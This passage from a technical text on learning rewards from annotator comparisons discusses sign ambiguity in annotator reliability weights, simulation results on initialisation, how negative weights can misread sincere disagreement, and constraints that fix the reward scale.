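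The factor that sets the scale can be negative here, which leaves the sign of the reward open. Reversing all the rewards and the signs of all the α_k changes no prediction, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in everyone, so that the first training step follows the majority. They tested this on simulated annotators, with 200 runs for each mixture:

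| Annotators | Correct sign, rewards start at zero | Correct sign, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, starting from zero found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered those who reversed their labels, and failed when reliable annotators were in the minority. An annotator who reversed only some labels got a weight near zero or slightly above.

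The model cannot represent sincere disagreement. If the second population in the table labeled A against B, the model would fit the votes exactly with a reward gap of 4.60 in favor of A, an α of 0.30 for the majority, and an α of −1 for the minority. It would then treat the votes of people who strongly dislike A as the strongest evidence for A, although the true average gap is −0.41. A negative α is therefore safe only if there is independent reason to think the person is mistaken or malicious.

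### Fixing the scale

Hosseini and colleagues set the largest absolute value of α_k to 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign. Shen and colleagues fix both. They model one person's reward as a weighted sum of known scores, such as accuracy and brevity, and require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Weights of 2 and 1 at a temperature of 1 then become 2/3 and 1/3 at a temperature of 1/3, with the same predictions. Reversing the signs would make the weights sum to −1, which the constraint rules out.

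The constraint fails if the person dislikes something that one of the scores measures, because no allowed weights can represent that dislike. It also can't make up for missing comparisons. If the compared answers never differ in some combination of scores, Shen and colleagues' estimate of its weight depends on their prior.

Fixing the scale also doesn't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. If an analyst fits weights on that fixed scale for each person and averages them, everyone has the same total influence, including someone who cares ten times as much as the rest. The response-time method lets strong feelings count for more, but it measures each person's utility relative to the noise in their own decisions. The average it gives equals the average utility only if that noise is the same for everyone.
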